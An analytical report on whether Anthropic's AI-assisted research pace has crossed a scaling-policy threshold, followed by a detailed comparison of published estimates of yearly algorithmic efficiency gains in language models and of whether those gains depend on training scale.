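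The August statement and the threshold may refer to different ratios. The statement was about how much faster AI makes Anthropic's research, while the threshold compares the overall pace with an earlier pace. On METR's figures, if the pace doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI had not doubled its speed, even though its models were improving at twice the old rate.

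Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, whereas Anthropic has said only that it may do so soon. The central estimate of the pace is about two, which is close to the threshold, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The true figure is therefore roughly as likely as not to be above two.

The choice of baseline could change the result in either direction. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, whereas METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which includes Anthropic's slow stretch. If the fastest sustained rate in that period was 15% above the average, using it as the baseline lowers the acceleration from 1.9 to about 1.65. But AI tools were already helping researchers somewhat in 2025, which would have raised the baseline and made the acceleration look smaller.

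The causal condition is easier to meet, because it only requires a plausible explanation. METR's 80% clearly meets it, but it is less clear whether Tadepalli's 44% does. The policy contrasts AI's contribution with faster growth in compute and, at least in Cotra's summary, doesn't say how to count compute that a company bought because of AI. Anthropic could resolve this by stating whether it means AI's total effect or only its direct effect.

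Cotra's conclusion is reasonable but not certain. The policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects as well as what it observes, so waiting for a measurement clearly above two would make little sense. Measurements lag behind the research that produces the models, and by the time the interval excluded two, the company would probably be well past the threshold.

### What readers can check

Much of the argument about pace is still public despite the redactions. METR's chart of AECI scores includes internal models, so readers can fit their own lines and see how much each model affects the fit. They can also compare the released models with Epoch AI's public index. They can see how much METR's estimate changed under different assumptions, but they can't repeat that analysis without the underlying benchmark scores.

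METR's overall judgment is close to what the AECI shows, so the redacted evidence seems not to have changed the central estimate much. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but even without the redacted evidence there is some reason to believe in an acceleration of about 1.9, and good reasons to doubt its exact size.

The attribution to AI is much harder to check. Readers can follow Tadepalli's arithmetic, but they cannot check whether research compute grew as he supposes. They also cannot see why METR is so confident about training compute, or how it arrived at 80%. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is relevant to whether the faster pace can continue.

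METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. METR says the redactions leave readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

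Publishing the redacted evidence might not end the dispute. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are uncertain how to combine it. Publication would at least let other evaluators check whether they reach the same conclusion. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

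Anthropic also proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of its own figures. Tadepalli's argument depends on this kind of data, but a single snapshot can't show whether research compute grew faster after October 2025 than before. To show that, Anthropic would have to publish figures going back to at least March 2024, when METR's baseline begins.

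## Estimating the yearly gain in effective compute

Estimating researcher uplift from a capabilities index requires knowing software's share of the growth in effective compute, which depends on how much more efficient software becomes each year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports that published estimates of this yearly gain range from 3 to 60 times. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, software accounts for 42% of the growth in effective compute at the low end of that range and 73% at the high end, measured on a logarithmic scale. With a labour exponent of 0.5, doubling a company's overall pace would then require an uplift of about 11 at the low end and about 6 at the high end.

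Over three years, the low end compounds to a 27-fold saving in training compute and the high end to a 216,000-fold saving. Some of the disagreement is ordinary uncertainty, but much of it arises because researchers use the same name for different quantities.

### Fitting a scaling law to past models

The figure of about three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It measures performance by loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word of a test text.

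A scaling law is an equation that predicts loss from the size of a training run. They started from this one:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that remains however large the model and its dataset become. The other letters are constants.

Ho and colleagues model efficiency gains as multipliers on parameters (N) and training text (D). They replace N with N × e^(gt) and D with D × e^(ht), where t is years since a reference date. In this equation, a newer model behaves like an older one with more parameters and more text. They then fit the constants, including the growth rates g and h, to the observed losses. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply. If effective parameters grew 1.5-fold each year and effective text grew 1.8-fold (an invented split), effective compute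 would grow 2.7-fold.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" gives a central estimate of 2.7 times for the yearly gain in effective compute, which people usually round to three. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a gain of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. Of the roughly 90 versions of the equation tested, the ten that predicted best gave a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a gain of about 22,000 times, but the data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000 times.

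The equation uses the date as its only measure of how good a developer's methods are, so it treats all developers as equally efficient on a given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how this can bias the result in either direction. If developers with better methods also use more text, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to the text and underestimates software progress. If they use less text because they are already ahead, the regression underestimates the benefit of large datasets and attributes the difference to the passage of time, which overestimates software progress.

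There is some evidence for the second kind of bias. Ho and colleagues estimate β, the exponent on data, at around 0.04, while experiments that held the methods fixed gave about 0.37. The formula for the growth rate of data efficiency has β in its denominator, so Whitfill calculates, as a first pass, that the estimated growth rate could be about nine times too high. If that applied to the whole growth rate, a gain of 2.7 times a year would become about 1.1 times. He warns that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

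A yearly gain as low as 1.1 times seems unlikely. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models that used the same amount of training compute, GPT-3 and the much newer gpt-oss-20b. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and Epoch AI estimates that this implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. A single comparison isn't conclusive, but this one doesn't depend on the regression.

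### Reading efficiency from a capabilities index

Pretraining loss leaves out what models learn in later stages, such as how to reason at length. A capabilities index includes some of that. Ho and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on the index, relate it to compute with a straight line:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. The average k across the three Llama families was 0.168. For models at the frontier of capability, the calculated value of b rose by 0.297 a year.

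This rise can be expressed as a compute factor, which is how many times more compute the old methods would need to gain 0.297 units. The natural logarithm of compute would have to rise by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 5.9, which gives the figure of about six times a year. For example, a developer using last year's methods would need 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model that uses this year's methods and 10²⁵ FLOP.

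The result is very sensitive to k, because k determines both how much of the rise in capability is attributed to compute and what the remainder, b, is divided by. Suppose frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year while training compute grows 4.5-fold, which is 1.5 on the natural logarithmic scale. With a k of 0.168, compute accounts for 0.25 of the rise, b is 0.30, and the yearly factor is about 6. With a k of 0.12, compute accounts for only 0.18, b is 0.37, and the factor is about 22. With a k of 0.20, the factor is about 3.5.

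These values of k are realistic. The Llama 2 models gave 0.20 and the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12, for which Ho and colleagues report yearly gains of 4 and 20 times. Their estimate of k from all models with known compute gave a gain of 2.7 times a year. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the estimate attributes the effects of both to compute. A regression on compute and release date together gave 20 times a year, but as in the 2024 study, it is hard to separate the effects of two things that grew together. Six times a year is a reasonable middle figure, though its k comes from only twelve models.

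The formula also assumes that better methods raise b and do not change k. Suppose that an old method has a k of 0.15 and a new one has a k of 0.18, and that they do equally well at 10²¹ FLOP. To match the new method, the old one would then need 2.5 times as much compute at 10²³ FLOP, 6.3 times as much at 10²⁵ and 10 times as much at 10²⁶. If a developer keeps the new method and raises its training compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, an analyst who still uses 0.15 will find that b has risen, as if software had become 1.6 times as efficient, even though the method is the same. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem but had too little data to test for it.

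### Catch-up progress

The highest estimates measure catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability level that an earlier model has reached. The efficiency frontier consists of the first model to reach that level and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before it. Fitting a line to the logarithm of these models' training compute over time gives the yearly rate.

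In December 2025, Aaron Scher did this for models from 2023 to 2025. He used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a line at each of twelve capability levels. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the levels he found most informative fell almost 60-fold. The average is higher mainly because the line at one level fell 30,000-fold a year, which Epoch AI treats as an obvious outlier. Without that level, the average would be about 25-fold, so the median seems the better summary. After considering other evidence, Scher guessed 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

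Two of Alibaba's Qwen models show what such a line measures. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on benchmarks and used about a tenth of the training compute. That is a gain in effective compute of about 40 times a year. But the newer model reasons before it answers, which produces so much more text that it costs more to run than the older one. Some of the cost has moved from training to inference (running the finished model).

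Critics of the analysis raise this point and two others. Developers may tune later models more closely to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Either could let a later model match an earlier one's score without matching its ability. All three problems make catch-up look faster than it is.

Scher answers the point about inference by arguing that running a model usually costs little compared with what a malicious user could afford. This is a good reply if the question is whether a dangerous capability has spread. It is less convincing for a company that wants to run thousands of automated researchers, because the cost of each task limits how many researchers it can run.

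The method also tends to select errors, because it looks for the lowest compute at each level and a model whose compute has been underestimated can easily set the record. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave a gain of about 200 times a year, until he corrected a few such figures. The estimate can also be too high if the first model to reach a level was inefficient. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with around a fifth of the training compute, and Ho and colleagues point out that a careless reading would turn this into a gain of 5¹² times a year, or more than 200 million.

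Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, obtain estimates spanning much of the published range from a single dataset. They analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their regression separates the effect of training compute from progress shared by the whole field, the advantages of particular developers and the peculiarities of each model. Shared progress multiplied the effective compute from a given amount of training compute by 7.5 between the first and last parts of the period, or by roughly 3.5 each year.

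They also tracked the smallest amount of compute that was enough to score 15%, after adjusting for guesses. It fell 50-fold among major developers and close to 8,000-fold when they included small ones. Over the two and a half years of data, it fell about 5-fold and 36-fold a year, respectively. These rates are higher because the smallest successful model benefits from both its developer's private methods and shared ones, and is often unusually efficient even for that developer. Two models from the same firm can differ more than 40-fold in efficiency.

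At the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to training compute. So fast catch-up below the frontier doesn't imply that the leaders' methods are improving at the same rate.

### How the capability level affects the answer

Catch-up estimates also depend on which capability level the analyst picks. An early method can often reach an easy level with a little more compute, so a newer method appears to save little. At a hard level, the early method might need vastly more compute or never succeed, so the newer one appears to save almost all the compute. Suppose an old method needs 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to recognise 60% of images correctly and a new one needs 10²⁰, which is a gain of a factor of 2. If recognising 80% takes 10²³ FLOP with the old method and 10²¹ with the new one, the estimated gain at that level is a factor of 100.

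Epoch AI found that measuring progress in image recognition at an easy or a hard performance level could change the estimated pace by around a factor of ten. A regression avoids this choice by averaging over levels, but *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that this method needs a lot of data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

How much of the variation for language models comes from difficulty is hard to tell. Ho and colleagues checked their index result by measuring how quickly the compute needed fell within narrow ranges of capability. The yearly reduction was 3-fold in the range from 0.9 to 1.2 units, 400-fold from 1.2 to 1.5 and only 2-fold from 2.1 to 2.4, with a median of about 10-fold. If difficulty were the main cause, the reductions should rise steadily with capability. They don't, so much of the spread is probably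 noise from fitting each line to a handful of models.

The estimated gain also depends on the test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with hard mathematics problems, the gain from shared progress over the period rose from 7.5 times to 11 times.

### Learning from a stronger model

Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation) or on new material written by a strong model (synthetic data). Both methods can greatly reduce the compute needed to train the small model. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a model called BERT and took only 3% of the compute.

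The apparent gain of more than 30 times leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. Training both BERT and the first small model takes 103% of the compute for BERT alone, so it saves nothing. If a hundred small models learn from BERT, each one's share of the total equals only 4% of BERT's compute. Whether to count the large model therefore depends on whether somebody has already trained it and lets others use it to train smaller ones.

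For regulators, a catch-up estimate should include distillation, because less wealthy developers will use any strong model they can access. A forecast of frontier progress should exclude it. Epoch AI notes that if the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distilling its results lets developers reach the same capability with less compute but doesn't produce a more capable model at 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic can't distil a model that nobody has trained yet, so a sixtyfold catch-up rate shouldn't go into the formula for how much uplift Anthropic needed to double its pace.

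Distillation may not explain most of the gap between the estimates, though. Ho and colleagues got about 6 times a year in their main index analysis, which left out distilled models, and about 5 when they included them. Companies rarely disclose how they trained a model, which weakens this evidence. For example, Ho and colleagues think OpenAI's o3, a frontier model, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

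### Whether better data counts

Epoch AI's best guess is that software becomes ten times as efficient each year. At that rate, it would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models are too similar in design for that to be plausible. Better data could account for much of the difference. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that few truly algorithmic improvements have had a massive impact. He says the main one is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and even that depends on good problems to train on.

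*Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested this more directly in a small-scale experiment. It paired every model recipe with every dataset to separate their contributions. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The open datasets ranged from OpenWebText in 2019, with about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), to far larger collections that use trained classifiers to choose useful text. Most of the gain came from the data. The experiment covered only pretraining, so it provides little evidence about the later stages, where reasoning models gain much of their ability.

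The older estimates can't separate the gains from better algorithms and better training text. In the 2024 regression, both appear as a model learning more from each word. Ho and colleagues state that their figure covers both.

It makes sense to count both when predicting how capable a model will be at a given budget, since the model benefits either way. The distinction matters more for judging whether progress could speed up without more spending. Good data is expensive, and synthetic data takes computing power to generate. If a company doubles its efficiency by buying better data, the gain appears as software progress, but a faster researcher with the same budget could not necessarily repeat it. However, AI might also make good data much cheaper to produce, and then the same gains would be evidence that AI research can speed itself up.

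### Choosing a figure for a forecast

In *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli settled on software progress of about 6.3 times a year. He estimated that software supplies 55% of progress and that training compute grows 4.5 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, software then grows 55/45 times as fast as compute, and 4.5^(55/45) is about 6.3.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, chose a much lower figure, equivalent to about 2.5-fold a year, because his model concerns how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. He therefore gave half the weight to an estimate that the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance falls 3.2-fold a year. The other half went to three estimates of training efficiency, including one of about 1.1-fold a year that counts only gains that don't vary with scale. Tadepalli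 finds that the overall rate is the largest source of uncertainty in his results.

Readers can also easily confuse a figure for software alone with one for effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the sixfold software estimate but says effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which it calls conservative. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Multiplying the fivefold and sixfold estimates gives about thirtyfold a year, three times the conservative figure.

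The table gives the main estimates with the question that each one answers.

| Method | Period | Models covered | Yearly gain | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling-law regression, Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 231 language models, pretraining only | About 3 times | How much less compute does it take to predict text equally well? |
| Regression with developer effects, Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | 809 language models | About 3.5 times | How much have methods shared across the field improved? |
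| Capabilities index, Ho and colleagues | 2023–2025 | Frontier models that were not known to be distilled; k from 12 Llama models | About 6 times | How much further does a leading developer's training compute go? |
| Efficiency frontier, Scher | 2023–2025 | The models that reached each level with the least compute | 16 times (median) to 60 times (weighted average) | How fast does it become cheaper to train a model that matches an existing one? |
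| Lowest compute for a fixed score, Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | The smallest models to score 15% on MMLU-Pro | About 5 times (major developers) to 36 times (all) | The same, for one fairly low level of capability |
| Cost of running models, used by Tadepalli | 2024–2025 | Models with openly available weights | About 3.2 times | How much more work can the same chips do once a model exists? |

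## Whether the gains hold for smaller models

Suppose a frontier developer's methods became six times as efficient last year, and a university group copies all of them for a model with a thousandth of the compute. The group won't necessarily get a sixfold gain, because the gain depends on how quickly each method improves as compute grows.

### How a gain can depend on scale

Part of a language model's loss remains however much compute goes into training. The rest, called the reducible loss, falls roughly as a power of training compute, C. It is approximately A·C^(−a) for an old method and B·C^(−b) for a new one, where A and B set the level of each curve and a and b set how steeply it falls.

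The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the old method's training compute would have to grow to match the result of the new method. If the new method uses C and the old one needs C′ to reach the same loss, then:

A · C′^(−a) = B · C^(−b)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every budget, as the formula for effective compute assumes. If the new method has the larger exponent, its gain grows with compute.

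Suppose b/a is 1.2 and the two methods do equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the gain there is 1. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a million times as much compute, the gain is (10⁶)^0.2, or about 16. Someone who tested the new method only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would conclude that it doesn't help. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the old method could match it with a quarter of the compute. If b/a is instead 0.8, a method with a gain of 16 at 10¹⁸ FLOP has no advantage left at 10²⁴ FLOP.

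Most improvements seem to have a roughly constant gain as compute increases. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes improvements to the scaling exponent as less common, and presents one whose gain over a standard Transformer rises with compute, reaching 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Even if these improvements are uncommon, they can account for most of the total gain if their gains keep growing.

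### From LSTMs to Transformers

The best evidence that this has happened comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that a 2024 regression by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implied.

They began with ablations, putting older components back into a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, to the start of each layer. The training algorithm AdamW reduced compute by a factor of 1.67 compared with a simpler one, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Different learning rate schedules made a difference of less than 5%.

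Together, the changes they tested explained less than a 10-fold gain. From other people's work, they estimated that changes they hadn't tested contributed less than another factor of 10. One of these is mixture of experts, a design in which each word passes through only part of the network. So at small scale they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold, out of the 22,000-fold gain.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to about 29 million parameters. All the models learned from the same web text, and each type had its own tuned learning rate. In the current version of the paper, reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for a Transformer with components from around 2017, and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. For the original switch from LSTM to Transformer, b/a is therefore about 1.33. The two Transformers have nearly parallel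 curves, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the later changes as having the same gain at every scale. (Taken literally, even that small difference in exponents would almost double the gain over a millionfold increase in compute.)

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the same increase in compute should go equally to parameters and text, with each growing about 3.2 times. This is called Chinchilla scaling, after the model Hoffmann's team trained. Kaplan's advice was wrong partly because it came from experiments on small models.

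The table shows how the gain from each change depends on the budget. The first row comes from the fitted curves, extrapolated above 10¹⁷ FLOP. The second row comes from a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive.

| Change in method | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to 2017-style Transformer, with the best division of compute for each | 14 | 60 | 280 | 1,300 | 5,800 |
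| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 18 |
| 2017-style to modern Transformer | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

As compute increases, the gain from Chinchilla scaling first shrinks and then grows, so it doesn't follow the simple formula with two exponents. Kaplan's rule happens to be almost exactly right at around 10¹⁹ FLOP and gets steadily worse above that.

At 2023 compute budgets, the current version of the paper, from November 2026, attributes a gain of 352 times to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers with Kaplan scaling. Chinchilla scaling contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the changes whose gain is the same at every scale contribute 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 times. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

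The first version of the paper accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, and Gundlach and colleagues still give that figure in their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, with close to 90% of the logarithmic gain depending on scale. The revision halved the total but hardly changed the share that depends on scale. It also left a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, up from about 3. Better data may account for some of the unexplained gain, since the study did not vary the training text.

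### What a small developer would have gained

On the current curves, a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have gained a factor of about 160 from all of these changes, compared with 3,360 at 2023 budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison for 2017 to 2025, using the first version's figures. Efficiency rose 155 times at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling about every 13 months, and 21,400 times along the rising frontier, doubling about every 7 months.

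Even the slower rate overstates progress for groups that already used Transformers, because most of the gain comes from switching to them. A group that was already using Transformers in 2018 and stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have gained less than a factor of 3 from all the other changes in the study.

The same switch can look like continuing progress when compute budgets are rising. Frontier training compute has grown by about 4.2 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post, describes a hypothetical field that adopts Transformers in 2018 and then invents nothing. A regression on release dates would still show algorithmic progress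 every year until 2025.

Small models may still have much to gain despite this history. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large budgets because budgets were growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look harder for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

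The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, but Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this extrapolation heroic, and adds that how much a gain depends on scale could itself change with scale.

The curves fit the measurements very well, and the 95% interval for the LSTM exponent is only ±0.001. But even an error that small matters over a millionfold increase in compute. The gain from the 2017-style Transformer grows 93-fold over that range if the LSTM exponent is 0.067, 71-fold if it is 0.068, and 123-fold if it is 0.066.

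Larger errors could come from the choice of settings or data, so Gundlach and colleagues also tried making the gap between the exponents a quarter larger or smaller. When they kept the curves matched to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, a spread of more than a factor of 70. When they changed only the gap, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times. The narrower range is the fairer test because the curves behind the wider one no longer match the experimental losses. The scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every case.

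One likely error would make the LSTM look worse at large scale than it is, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, cut a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Other settings might matter as much, and the best settings may change with model size.

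Results from 2017 offer a rough check at an intermediate scale. The fitted curves imply a gain of about 90 times at the budget of the first Transformers, a few times 10¹⁸ FLOP. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compared the reported training compute of those Transformers with that of earlier translation systems that performed about as well, and estimated a gain of 20 to 50 times. The earlier systems weren't plain LSTMs, and translation is a different task, so the figures needn't agree. The translation estimate still supports a much larger gain at 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁹ FLOP than the one Gundlach and colleagues measured at 10¹⁵, though it may also mean the fitted curve is too steep.

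Mixture of experts is a source of error in the other direction. Gundlach and colleagues assume it gives a constant gain of about 2 times. Forethought cites one study that estimates a gain of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20 times at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. If the studies are right, gains depend on scale even more than the 88% suggests.

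All of this concerns pretraining. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also works much better at scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before there is anything to reward. No one has measured this cleanly. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with gains that only appear when compute grows. It thinks better data is the more likely cause.

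### Testing the same changes at two sizes

Sanderson and colleagues tested more directly whether gains depend on scale, using nanoGPT, a small open version of GPT-2 that is also the basis of the NanoGPT speedrun. They sorted advances into compute-independent ones, which should help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which should help mainly at large scale. They then added each advance to two models, one with about 50 million parameters and one with about 110 million.

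Every model trained for 50,000 steps. The gain is 50,000 divided by the number of steps the changed model needed to match the unchanged model's final loss. LayerNorm is a kind of normalisation, and RoPE is a way of encoding word order. FlashAttention, multi-query attention and sparse attention are more efficient ways to run attention, the part of a Transformer that relates words to each other.

| Change | Expected type | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
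|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| RoPE | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| LayerNorm, RoPE and FlashAttention together | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

As expected, the compute-dependent changes made the small model less efficient and did little harm to the larger one. The larger models probably did better than these figures show. Both reached a lower loss than the unchanged model within the same 50,000 steps, so by the study's definition their gains should have been at least 1.

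The three changes labeled compute-independent produced the study's headline gain of about 3.5 times, but that figure holds only for the smaller model. Doubling the model's size cut the combined gain to 1.8 times, so the experiment doesn't support calling these changes independent of compute. Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, concludes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that progress could continue on fixed hardware. A gain of 1.8 times also supports that conclusion, but it represents much less progress.

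Extending the downward trend to larger models would also be a mistake. If the gain halved again with the next doubling in size, these changes would be slightly harmful in a model with 240 million parameters, yet developers use RoPE and descendants of LayerNorm in models thousands of times larger. The result more likely reflects early training. Sanderson and colleagues stopped after 50,000 steps to save money, whereas training the full model to convergence takes about 600,000. A change that helps a model learn faster at the start may save a smaller fraction of a complete run.

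Counting operations can miss savings in training time. FlashAttention hardly changed the number of steps, but it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the small model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one. A small developer who rents chips by the hour saves money as a result, even though the compute-equivalent gain is 1.

Developers of large models have had the opposite problem. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

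### Model families with the same slope

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also gives evidence that gains are about the same at every scale. It examines two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used the same methods at several sizes. If better methods lengthen the time horizon by the same factor at every level of compute, then a given multiple of compute should have the same proportional effect on the time horizon in both families.

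Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, time horizons rose in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, with similar slopes across model families and benchmarks. Ten times the compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within families and benchmarks. Correcting for Meta having trained all Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, regardless of size, raised this to 94.9%.

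An efficiency figure measured at the frontier would apply to every smaller model if the slopes were exactly equal, but a good fit to one shared slope is weak evidence that they are. Suppose the true slopes were 0.41 and 0.49, a ratio of 1.2. A shared slope of 0.45 would still explain about 99% of the variation if there were no other noise. But with that ratio, there could be no gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP and a 16-fold gain at 10²⁴ FLOP, so the test can't detect differences that would matter a great deal for a much smaller model.

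Whitfill and colleagues don't consider their evidence decisive either. They had 30 data points, inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and saw the lines flatten a little at the top. Both families are also modern Transformers, so they may well share a slope even if LSTMs have a different one. The old and new Transformers shared a slope in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

The two sets of results are compatible. Switching from one kind of network to another changed the slope a lot, while changes among recent Transformers seem to have affected it much less. A comparison of two models from 2024 is therefore more reliable than one based on a trend that goes back to 2012.

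### Where small models gain more

The experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data* gives the most direct estimate for small models. At budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, better recipes and data together multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year between 2019 and 2025. This is well below the usual frontier estimates, partly because some improvements only help in larger models. The experiment also left out synthetic data.

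A comparison of training costs gives a similar figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that Andrej Karpathy's nanochat now matches it for $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware and 2.5 to better use of the hardware, though these are guesses by someone who says he is no expert. The remaining factor of 40, or about 1.7x per year, would come from algorithms and data.

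Most of the gain in the data experiment, a factor of 12, came from better text, and this part may be larger for small models than for frontier ones. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters more than it does for a large model, which can learn from almost everything. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. Forethought cites a paper which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. If so, an estimate from frontier models could understate the gain from better data for a small model.

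The main advantage of small models is that they can learn from larger ones, through distillation or synthetic data. They can therefore improve as the larger models do, even if nobody invents a better way to train a small model from scratch. The same blog post argues that this is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of a given quality has been falling about threefold a year.

Mertens and colleagues found a pattern that fits. After adjusting for release date, they estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, while DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently as they did. Microsoft is known for its Phi models, which are small and were trained largely on synthetic text, so much of its advantage may come from learning from stronger models. Such learning also helps explain why MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*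 (2025) found very high catch-up rates, from 16 to 60 times a year.

Small developers get these gains only if leading developers share their models or methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a frontier company may keep its best ideas and data secret, which could slow progress substantially for everyone else.

### Why yearly gains may not multiply

Forecasters often multiply yearly gains together, so tenfold a year becomes a thousandfold in three years. This is valid only if the earlier gains still apply to the models developers train later.

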